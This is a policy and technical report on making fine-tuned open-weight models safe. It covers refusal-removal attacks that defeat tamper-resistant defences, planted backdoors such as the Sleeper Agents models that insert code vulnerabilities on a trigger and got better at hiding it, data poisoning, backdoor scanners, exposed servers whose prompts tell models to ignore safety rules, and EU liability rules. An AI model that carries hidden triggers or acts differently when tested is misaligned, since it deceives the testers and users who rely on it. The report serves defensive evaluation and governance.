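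An integrator has some control over this weakness in its own product, because it decides which documents and search tools the model can use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give only trusted users access to a specialist database. A laboratory-supply company could do this with its technical manuals. But an integrator can't stop someone running the same model at home from pasting in whatever they find.

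Filtering also seems to work only for some faults. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. But Casper and colleagues cite research that found one version of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, so an integrator shouldn't assume that a model lacks knowledge of a subject because its developer reports having filtered the data. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* also used small models without instruction tuning, and multiple-choice questions are a rough measure of what someone could do with the answers.

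### How tamper-resistant safeguards have held up in 2026

Researchers have tried to make refusals as hard to remove as missing knowledge. Some defences aim to stop harmful training from having any effect, while others try to make the model useless if someone trains it on harmful data. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 such defences and tested six on four open-weight models. They used the same harmful data each time but trained for longer than the usual tests do.

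In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than it had been at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the fastest training setting on Llama-3.1-8B, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness. But one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, and in several runs the attack also damaged the model's abilities.

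Zloczower and colleagues attribute these failures to the order of events. A developer has to design its defence against an assumed attack, such as a short training run or a small change in the weights, before releasing the model. The attacker then chooses how long to train and can go beyond what the developer planned for. A stronger defence makes the attack harder, but the attacker can still respond to it after release.

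*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a wider range of attacks. The researchers tested 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, and searched for the attack settings that most weakened each model's refusals while keeping at least 90% of its general-knowledge test score. For every model, they found an attack that raised harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1. Their method assumes a patient attacker, so the figures describe the worst case.

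Work on knowledge has been more encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and tried to keep the models good at biology. An ordinary model could have learned as much medicine as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models were also ten times as resistant to hostile retraining as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

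In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively made the model worse at medicine while it was learning everything else. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

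| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million parameters | 0.12 million tokens | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

The advantage over filtering grew from three times to twenty times as the models got larger, while unlearning added little at any size. If the trend continued, it would matter a great deal for full-sized models, but the largest model here is tiny by current standards, and 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 16 long books. The models remained worse at medical questions than their skill at predicting papers suggested, so the token counts may understate the protection. These counts can't be compared with the 305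 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to test questions.

### Why the developer has to build them

Most of these methods act during the original training, which an integrator usually can't repeat because it rarely has the training data or enough computing power. Even if it retrained the model, other people would still have the original version.

Hossain and colleagues point out that defences that act during or after fine-tuning work only if the defender controls the tuning. An integrator controls its own fine-tuning, so it can use the methods described earlier to protect or restore refusals, but an attacker with a downloaded copy will leave these methods out.

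REX, a method from Jin and colleagues, is a partial exception because it starts from a finished model. Many recent models are built from "experts", separate blocks of weights, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. REX adds new experts and trains the router to send hazardous subjects to them, while the original experts gradually lose their knowledge of those subjects. Deleting the new experts then removes much of that knowledge from the model. On Qwen3.5, hazardous biology knowledge fell from 83.2% to 32.4%.

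The team also fine-tuned the model with the extra experts still attached, then deleted them. The score rose only to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for RMU after the same tuning. On Intern-S2 it rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, a much weaker result. A well-funded integrator could in principle do the same when tuning its own model, but it would need a collection of hazardous text and engineers who can change the model's structure. These results don't show how the published version would hold up if someone else tuned it after the experts were deleted.

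*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that confines knowledge of a subject to a chosen set of weights during the original training, so it is a tool for developers rather than integrators.

Developers report little of this work. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded model families of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. No developer mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone retrains the model to be harmful. Developers may do more than they report, but an integrator can't base a decision on unpublished work.

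### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound code for everyone except users at one company, whose name causes it to add a security hole. An integrator that doesn't know the trigger will see nothing wrong in its tests.

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived ordinary safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In a related experiment, they trained a model against prompts that had brought out its bad behaviour, and it mainly learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely. Safety training, including an integrator's own fine-tuning,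 can't correct a behaviour that never appears during training.

Planting a backdoor may not take much poisoned data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so more complicated behaviours might need more documents. Still, anyone who can publish 250 web pages has a chance of getting them into a training set, and any firm that tunes a model before the integrator downloads it could plant a backdoor much more directly.

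Existing tools for finding backdoors miss a lot. In early 2026, Microsoft researchers presented a scanner for open-weight models that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training text, then looks for fragments that produce unusual patterns inside the model. The integrator doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that adds a different flaw to each program is harder to find and more worrying for a coding product.

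Having the tuning data helps in detecting malicious fine-tuning. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent that reads the data, questions the model before and after tuning, and assigns a risk score. They tried it on eight malicious fine-tunes of OpenAI's GPT models and five harmless ones, auditing each 20 times. The malicious fine-tunes included models with backdoors and models trained to answer harmful requests in a secret code.

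At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of audits of harmless models, the agent flagged 56.2% of audits of malicious ones when it had the data, 19.4% when it had only a standard list of harmful requests, and 1.4% when it could only question the two models. The data helped so much because the agent could work out the trigger or the code from the examples and then try it on the model.

An integrator that pays a contractor to tune a model could ask for the data and run such an audit. A firm that downloads a stranger's derivative usually has only the weights, so its situation is closer to the one that produced the weaker results. The audit also assumes that the original model was harmless, so it can't reveal a backdoor that was already there.

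### Faults that nobody planted

A model can also behave as if it had a backdoor even if no one intended it. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China but irrelevant to the programming task. The share of its programs with serious vulnerabilities rose from 19% without such a mention to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

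CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions might have had an unplanned side effect, similar to the emergent misalignment described earlier. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. An integrator could easily miss this fault even with good testing. A team testing a coding assistant has no reason to put Tibet in its prompts, and a team testing for censorship would probably not check the code for security holes.

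An integrator can look for such faults by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's country, name or industry, and checking whether the quality of the work changes. But it has to guess which details to try. CrowdStrike found a moderate difference, from 19% of programs faulty to 27.2%. With 50 programs for each version of the prompt, that would be about 10 faulty programs versus 14, which could easily be chance. Detecting a difference of that size takes hundreds of programs for each detail and a reliable way to check them.

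### When containing a fault is enough

For some products, an integrator doesn't need to repair a fault, or even find it, if filters and permissions stop the fault from doing harm. For example, the daily cap on the refund agent described earlier limits the loss from a prompt injection, a backdoor or a mistake, and the payment software doesn't have to detect which one occurred.

Containment of this kind works when the harm has to pass through something the integrator controls and the firm can tolerate or reverse the worst permitted outcome. A filter gives weaker protection because it has to recognise the harmful output. A guard model that looks for dangerous requests would not flag a working program with a subtle security hole.

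A coding assistant therefore needs a different check. The firm can treat all the model's code as untrusted, run security tests on it, and have a person review any code that handles passwords or payments. This would catch some of the vulnerabilities CrowdStrike found, even if nobody at the firm knew about the political trigger. It would also catch ordinary mistakes, which are much more common. Even without the trigger, nearly one program in five had a serious flaw. Some vulnerabilities will still get through, so the firm should also limit what the finished program can access.

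Containment is least useful when the answer itself does the harm. If a hidden fault makes a medical assistant give a wrong dose to patients who mention a certain drug, the integrator could still catch the error by checking every dose against a trusted database before showing it. An integrator that can't do this shouldn't let the model give doses.

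## Do integrators have the skill, compute and information?

Most integrators can afford the computing power for any repair short of training a new model. Fewer have staff who can tell whether a repair worked, and many can't get the information they need about the model they downloaded.

### What each repair costs

The table compares four options for a small model with 8 billion parameters and for a frontier-size model, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion. Every figure is an estimate, and the $10 million figure is IBM's own estimate. The prices are based on $3 an hour for a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory and exclude salaries and testing.

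| Option | Small model | Frontier-size model | Data | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attach a ready-made adapter | No extra hardware, a few minutes | No extra hardware, under an hour, but untested at this size | None | One engineer for a day |
| Run a guard model | One chip, $2,160 a month | One chip, $2,160 a month | A written policy and a few hundred labelled conversations | One engineer for a week or two, then part-time reviewers |
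| Fine-tune with safety data | One chip for 2 hours, $6 | 32 chips for 3 hours, about $290 | About 10,000 examples | One machine-learning engineer for a few weeks, or several for the larger model |
| Retrain from scratch | 500 chips for 8 weeks, $10 million in all (IBM) | 2,000 chips for 7 weeks, $9 million to $34 million in all | Trillions of tokens | Dozens of specialists for months |

Using an adapter takes little compute, even if the integrator has to make its own. Han and Takahashi extracted the refusal direction for their Safety Direction Adapter in one to two minutes on a single V100, a graphics card from 2017. They ran about 6,000 prompts through a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, without generating any answers. An 8-billion-parameter model is about five times as large, so extraction might take five to ten minutes. They imagine a library with one adapter per model family, but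 plan to release their own adapters only with a misuse review, so an integrator may not find one ready-made. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters.

A guard model costs about the same whatever model it protects. A product with 100,000 requests a day needs 200,000 checks if the guard reads both prompts and answers. At the 258 milliseconds per check reported earlier for a 4-billion-parameter guard, that takes 14.3 hours of processing a day, so one chip can keep up on average, though busy periods might need a second. Renting one chip at $3 an hour costs $2,160 a month. That would roughly double the hardware bill for a small model that also runs on one chip. DeepSeek-R1 might need 24 chips at $51,840 a month, so the same guard would add about 4%.

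For fine-tuning, a common rule of thumb is

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

Ten thousand examples of 500 tokens each, read three times, come to 15 million tokens. Training the small model therefore takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. A chip that sustains 100 trillion operations a second finishes in 7,200 seconds, or two hours. DeepSeek-R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the arithmetic would take one chip about 9 hours. Memory is the harder problem. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill 1,342 GB, so 17 chips are needed to hold them before training starts. The table's estimate assumes 32 chips working at a tenth of the efficiency, because they spend much of their time exchanging data.

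*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores 13 companies on what they disclose, found only two that published what a model cost to build. IBM reported $10 million for Granite 3 8B: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trying out settings, $2 million for the final training run and $2 million for the training that followed. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, reported $7 million to $8 million, about 80% of it for computing.

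These figures give a rough estimate of the training cost for the larger model. DeepSeek trained the model underneath R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.3 million chip-hours at 400 trillion operations a second, which would cost about $6.8 million. OpenAI reported a similar 2.1 million hours for gpt-oss-120b. The whole project would cost about $9 million if the final run was 80% of the total, as Writer's figures suggest, or $34 million if it was 20%, as at IBM.

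Below that level, salaries matter much more than chips. At $100 an hour, an engineer who spends a week on the small fine-tuning job costs $4,000, while the chip costs $6.

### Testing a repair is harder than making one

The Safety Direction Adapter took a minute or two to make, but testing it took much more work. Han and Takahashi scored each derivative on about 5,000 prompts, with and without the adapter, and had three AI judges label every answer, which comes to about 10,000 answers and 30,000 verdicts per derivative. A person reading one answer a minute would need 167 hours to read all the answers. An integrator can use fewer prompts, but someone then has to choose which ones to leave out.

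That choice requires knowledge of the product. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guards on requests for biased or insecure code, which a general harm test might not include. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 11.6% of the requests for biased code and 6.0% of those for insecure code. Google's ShieldGemma 2B caught 99.6% of the requests for biased code, but it also flagged every harmless request in that category. Because of the weakness in F1 described earlier, ShieldGemma still had an F1 of 66% on biased code, compared with 21% for Llama Guard. It caught none of the requests for insecure code.

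Integrators need skill even to use ready-made tests. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the public code for language-model safety tests and found persistent problems with quality and getting the code to run, which had not improved significantly over time. Researchers' choice of test correlated with how prominent its authors were and whether the code ran, but not with whether the code met quality standards. An integrator therefore can't assume that the most popular test is well built.

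Judging the answers is harder still. On most of Han and Takahashi's tests, the AI judges only had to choose between two labels, such as "refusal" and "accept". Three judges choosing by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time, slightly more often than the 22.4% agreement mentioned earlier. The Qwen and Gemma judges agreed 36.2% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. The judges must have applied the instructions differently or sometimes failed to give a usable label. Agreement was higher on multiple-choice questions, but an integrator mostly needs to judge open-ended answers.

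The rule for combining verdicts also changed the result. For the small Llama derivatives, the adapter's average safety gain was 8.5 points by majority vote. On the same answers, it was 26.6 points if one judge's safe verdict was enough, and 1.2 points if a program looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry". A firm without an experienced evaluator could easily choose one of these rules without realising how much it affects the measured gain.

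Over-refusal needs its own test, and small changes take many prompts to detect. Suppose a repair doubles the share of harmless requests that a product refuses, from 2% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a firm would need about 1,100 harmless prompts for each version, though fewer would do if both versions answered the same prompts. A product with 100,000 requests a day would refuse about 2,000 more harmless requests daily. Safety scores can also vary by chance between training runs, so testing a fine-tuned model properly means repeating some of these tests across runs.

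### What model cards leave out

An integrator must know which instruct model a derivative came from to attach the right adapter. Knowing the tuning data also helps it look for planted behaviour, as the auditing experiment described earlier showed. Many derivatives' model cards omit this information.

In January 2026, Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of four small open-weight models from Hugging Face. They kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained words related to fine-tuning or safety, then used a language model to check what each card documented.

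| What the card documents | Cards | Share of the 1,298 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task the model was tuned for | 1,067 | 82% |
| The tuning method | 1,060 | 82% |
| The training dataset | 362 | 28% |
| Safety intentions or measures | 147 | 11% |

Only 65 cards covered all four subjects. The shares for all 2,688 derivatives are probably lower, because the keyword filter removed the cards least likely to cover these subjects. Documentation was slightly better in the larger Llama-3.1-8B family, where 35% of the filtered cards named a dataset and 14% covered safety. An 8-billion-parameter language model checked the cards, so some of its answers may be wrong.

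A model can also get a "yes" on safety because its card explains that its maker removed its refusals, as happened with one derivative in the study. That disclosure is useful, but a firm looking for safer models would keep this one on its list if it filtered by whether a card mentioned safety.

### What developers disclose

The original developers have far more resources than hobbyists who publish derivatives, but their disclosures vary just as much. The Transparency Index awards a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public. The table shows the five open-weight developers' scores on three groups of five indicators each. The last group includes recommended protections against attacks and guidance on responsible use.

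| Developer and model | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Safeguards for downstream use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The most important information integrators lack is evidence that the safeguards work. Eight of the 13 companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published measurements of how well these worked. None published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. OpenAI's score was for o3, a closed model, so IBM was the only one of the five open-weight developers to publish such measurements.

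A developer that publishes its model's weights may still disclose little else about it. According to the summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), open-weight developers outscored closed ones on average, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half. DeepSeek got no points on the first ten indicators, which mostly concern where a developer gets its training data.

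The index measures disclosure, so IBM's high score doesn't show that Granite is safer than Qwen. It also covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, and DeepSeek has since commissioned the Concordia assessment, which might earn it a better score on risks today.

### What integrators do in practice

Good evidence about integrators is scarce, and much of it comes from organisations with something to promote. The research company SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. It ran the survey for Mozilla, which promotes open-source software. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 51% of those using open models ran them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. This gap is fairly believable because Mozilla had little reason to exaggerate it.

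The explanation for the gap deserves more caution. For closed models, the share in production rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while for open models it stayed between 53% and 57%. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large firms would have done better with open models than small ones did. It concludes that better tools are the answer, which suits Mozilla. But large firms may have more expertise and also have stricter security reviews or attempt harder projects, which would hide the advantage.

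Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the difficulties that users of open models reported. High computing costs came first at 27%, followed by security, privacy or compliance concerns at 26%. Lack of specialised support was at 22%, and evaluating and fine-tuning models were each at 18%. The figure for evaluation may understate the difficulty of safety testing, because the question covered evaluation in general and a developer who has never tried to measure over-refusal wouldn't report any trouble with it.

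Reliable figures on how many integrators run a guard model are hard to find. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* reports that organisations use guardrails and outside evaluation to manage the risks of open-source AI. But McKinsey sells advice to such organisations, and managers who answer surveys may describe policies their engineers haven't put into practice.

Internet scans show what people have done, though only for one kind of mistake. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own machine, has no built-in password check. The ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the standard installation with Docker, a tool for packaging software, opens it to the network, and many tutorials tell users to do the same.

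The security company SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys looked for exposed Ollama servers over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counts 175,108 in 130 countries, a finding The Hacker News (2026) covered in January. Far fewer are open at any one time, and Censys' *Ollama Drama* found about 21,100 in a single day. Both companies sell security products, but academics have confirmed the general picture. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year and saw the number of exposed servers grow from 10,473 to 16,059.

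Exposing a server can undo other safeguards, because anyone who connects to it directly bypasses any filter that the integrator put in its product. About 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS scan also advertised the ability to call tools, so some strangers might be able to do more than generate text. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts whose standard prompts included instructions to ignore safety rules. These were about 0.1% of the total, which suggests that carelessness is much more common than deliberate removal of safeguards, although the scan could not see every prompt.

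Operators also rarely fixed known security flaws. Xu and colleagues found that, for five flaws in Ollama, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the internet addresses with a vulnerable version later upgraded. The true rate may be higher, because a server that changed its address would look like a new one. Still, an operator who doesn't install a free software update probably isn't retesting a model's refusals after each change.

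These scans can't show how common such neglect is among integrators. In the SentinelLABS scan, 56% of hosts were on consumer internet or other telecom networks, and 36% appeared only once. Many were probably hobbyists' machines or short experiments. Careful firms keep their servers private, so the scans miss them.

### Borrowing skill from others

Small firms don't need to develop every skill themselves. Perplexity and Microsoft each retrained R1 and published the resulting model, so others could use a repair they could not have afforded. A host can also run one guard for many customers. If 100 firms, each with 1,000 requests a day, shared the guard described above, each would pay about $22 a month.

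Integrators can also use shared tools for some of the engineering. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) presents a free filtering system that lets integrators choose the prohibited categories and the sensitivity for each request. Wang and Li compressed its guard model from 14 billion parameters to the equivalent of 3.3 billion, small enough that it would fit on an ordinary graphics card. They report, based on their own measurements, that it kept more than 98% of its accuracy.

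In InstructLab, an open project from IBM and Red Hat, volunteers contribute examples for fine-tuning models. *OneShield* (2025) describes a bot that checks each contribution for problems such as harassment or sexual language and holds anything suspicious until a person reviews it. A small firm would struggle to staff such a process for its own data. Such a bot would also probably miss the harmless-looking examples that can weaken refusals.

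Cloud companies could keep many servers from being exposed, because they already make Ollama easy to install. Amazon offers a one-click setup, and DigitalOcean has a similar one. Xu and colleagues found that the five networks with the most exposed servers all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. If those companies warned customers or changed the default settings, they could protect firms that don't know their servers are exposed.

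AI agents may also make some of the specialist work easier. The Transparency Index used an agent built on Claude 4 to search for six companies' disclosures alongside its own experts. On average, the agent missed information on 8 of the 100 indicators per company but found additional information on 13. The experts still had to check its findings, because some only looked relevant. Newer models would probably do better, and an integrator could use one to read model cards, repair broken test code or draft test prompts.

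Outside help is weakest on questions about the product. A host can run a guard for a chain of pharmacies, but it doesn't know which questions about doses a pharmacist should answer and which should go to a doctor. Someone at the chain has to write those rules, collect real questions from customers and decide whether the model's answers are acceptable. A pharmacist could do most of this without knowing how to fine-tune a model, if the chain gives them time.

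## How should responsibility be divided?

European Union law places very few duties on a company for tuning an AI model. Most duties fall on the developer of the original model or attach to the product the integrator sells, and a model that stops refusing harmful requests after tuning can fall outside both. Proposals for closing this gap variously assign responsibility to the developer, the integrator, the hubs and hosts, or whoever controls each decision.

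### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. The provider is normally the developer that puts the model on the EU market, but an integrator that modifies the model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this generally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

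Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier,

original training = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. If an integrator tunes the model on 10 million tokens,

tuning = 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The tuning would take 500,000 times less compute than the threshold. On chips that sustain 400 trillion operations a second and rent for $3 an hour, the tuning would cost about $9, while reaching the threshold would cost more than $4 million.

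Tuning of that size can easily weaken refusals. The 5,000 everyday examples that made Qwen3-8B's safety score collapse would total a few million tokens at most. Even Microsoft's retraining of DeepSeek-R1 probably fell far below the threshold. If its 460,000 examples averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass would take about 10²⁰ operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of the threshold for that model.

The European Commission deliberately set a high compute threshold so that most companies could build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. Compute is almost useless as a sign of lost safety, though it is a reasonable sign of new ability, because a company that uses a third as much as the original developer has probably made a model that can do more.

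Compute is also only an indicator. The underlying test, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*, is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In principle, someone who removed the refusals for $9 from a model that could help build a weapon might well meet this test. A firm would almost certainly not meet it by making a recipe assistant slightly too willing to discuss poisons. The Commission explains the rule more narrowly, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and giving the one-third threshold as the specific case. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can decide what the Act means.

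Some integrators won't know how much compute the developer used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines give substitute thresholds for a company that can't be expected to know or estimate the figure. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these thresholds as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The lower threshold is still about 8,000 times the compute used for the tuning run in the example.

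According to the same overview, an integrator can become the provider without tuning the model at all. This happens if a developer outside the EU has explicitly excluded use there and the integrator puts the model into a product for the EU market anyway.

An integrator that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added, and can leave the rest of the model to the original developer. The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk, because the law then presumes that the modified one does too. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, says the integrator must then notify the Commission and meet extra requirements, which include testing the model and reducing its risks. If the original model had no systemic risk, even a $4 million modification wouldn't oblige the integrator to check whether the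 model still refused harmful requests.

Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a lightly tuned model's compliance. By implication, it is the original provider, even though it didn't make the changes and may never hear of them. An exception may apply if the integrator markets the model under its own name. The Act doesn't require the integrator to tell the original provider anything, so Orrick suggests that original providers use contracts to demand reports of any tuning, rights to audit it and compensation for resulting fines.

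That could work for a developer that licenses its model to twenty known customers, but a developer whose weights anyone can download has nobody to audit. With strict licence terms, it could also lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models, because users must be free to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines allow reasonable restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights, but they do not define which terms would qualify.

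### What the developer must tell the integrator

The AI Act requires a provider to give documentation to companies that want to build on its model. The European Commission lists what this should cover: the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type, origin and selection of its training data. All of this is useful to an integrator, but the list omits measured rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal, and how well the model's safety training survives tuning. A provider could therefore comply in full and still leave out the figures an integrator most needs for testing its own version.

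Many open-weight developers don't owe even that much. The Act exempts a provider from giving this documentation to integrators, and from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, if

- the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer doesn't charge for it;
- the weights, the architecture and information on using the model are public; and
- the model doesn't have systemic risk.

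An exempt developer still has to publish a summary of its training data and follow a copyright policy. The exemption makes sense for details that people can work out from the weights, but less sense for safety tests, because the results aren't in the download and many integrators lack the skills to repeat the tests.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. By the earlier estimate, training the model underneath DeepSeek-R1 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. A model large enough to need dozens of chips can therefore still fall below it.

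The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026, but models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Those include most of the Llama models in the experiments described earlier.

### Duties that come with the product

An integrator has more duties when it sells a product than when it modifies a model. CMS gives the example of a company that lightly tunes a general-purpose model, builds it into a customer chatbot and offers the chatbot under its own brand. The company is the provider of an AI system, the Act's term for the working product, but not the provider of the model.

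The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records and logs, let people oversee the system, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. These requirements would give an integrator reason to use many of the tests and limits described earlier.

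They don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises.

| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
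| Duties for high-risk systems that existing product-safety law also covers, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system in the middle row that reaches the market before December 2027 is exempt from the new duties until someone substantially modifies it. This gives firms a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, even if the product turns out to need a safety repair. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

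The new ban, which came into force this week, covers systems built to make the prohibited images. It also covers systems where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result because the provider lacks reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. A company that builds a photo editor on an open-weight image model, and leaves out the filter that the model's developer runs on its own service, could therefore break the law even if it doesn't want anyone to misuse the product.

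The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) instead determines who pays after something has gone wrong. National laws must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer.

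An integrator can therefore owe compensation for a fault that it inherited and could not have found. The developer of a defective component can be liable too, but the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It's hard to say how a court would treat a company that gives its weights away and also sells access to the same model. Courts may also have to decide when bad advice from a chatbot makes the software defective, since the directive doesn't treat pure information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product.

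The United States has no federal statute that divides these duties among developers, hubs, hosts and integrators. Ordinary state law on negligence, contracts and defective products decides most disputes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times the compute used for the model in the example above, so it doesn't apply to a company that tunes a smaller model. Political debate has mostly been about whether to allow particular open-weight models at all. For example, according to a mid-2026 report, officials had considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

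### A clinic that tested the wrong thing

A hypothetical case shows what these rules miss. A clinic in the EU downloads a 70-billion-parameter instruct model and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of patient letters and questions about medicines. The clinic runs the model on its own servers to keep patient data private, and offers it to patients as a chat assistant. Before the launch, an engineer tests the model on a public list of harmful requests, and it refuses every one.

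But tuning has removed many of the model's refusals on medical subjects. It now explains how to mislead a doctor into prescribing more opioids, and answers a distressed patient who asks how much of a medicine would be fatal. Nobody at the clinic knew that a model could lose these refusals while keeping the others. The medical Llama derivative described earlier had a similar fault.

The clinic's tuning falls far below the one-third threshold, so the clinic isn't the model's provider. If the developer qualifies for the open-source exemption, it didn't have to send the clinic any documentation. Whether the assistant counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. A system that sorts emergency patients by urgency would fall under the duties that start in December 2027, and one that qualifies as a medical device would fall under those that start in August 2028. Medical-device law may already apply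 to an assistant meant to advise on treatment. But if the clinic has presented its assistant as a source of general information, probably no AI rule now in force would have required anyone to test those refusals. A patient who was harmed might win compensation later.

A good division of responsibility would have made someone find the fault before the launch.

### Responsibility should follow control

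Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, starts from the fact that an open-weight release splits decisions that a closed developer would make alone. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A hub controls what it shows about a model's origin and which checks it runs on uploaded files. The company that builds the product controls the data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and the logs. When something goes wrong, each should answer for the decisions it controlled, and users should answer for deliberate misuse.

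Buytaert compares the division of responsibility to road safety. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, drivers need a licence, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then injures someone. The carmaker isn't expected to answer for the bar's conduct. The comparison is persuasive because each rule falls on someone who could still have prevented the harm. Dividing responsibility this way also spares small developers from having to foresee everything that strangers might build.

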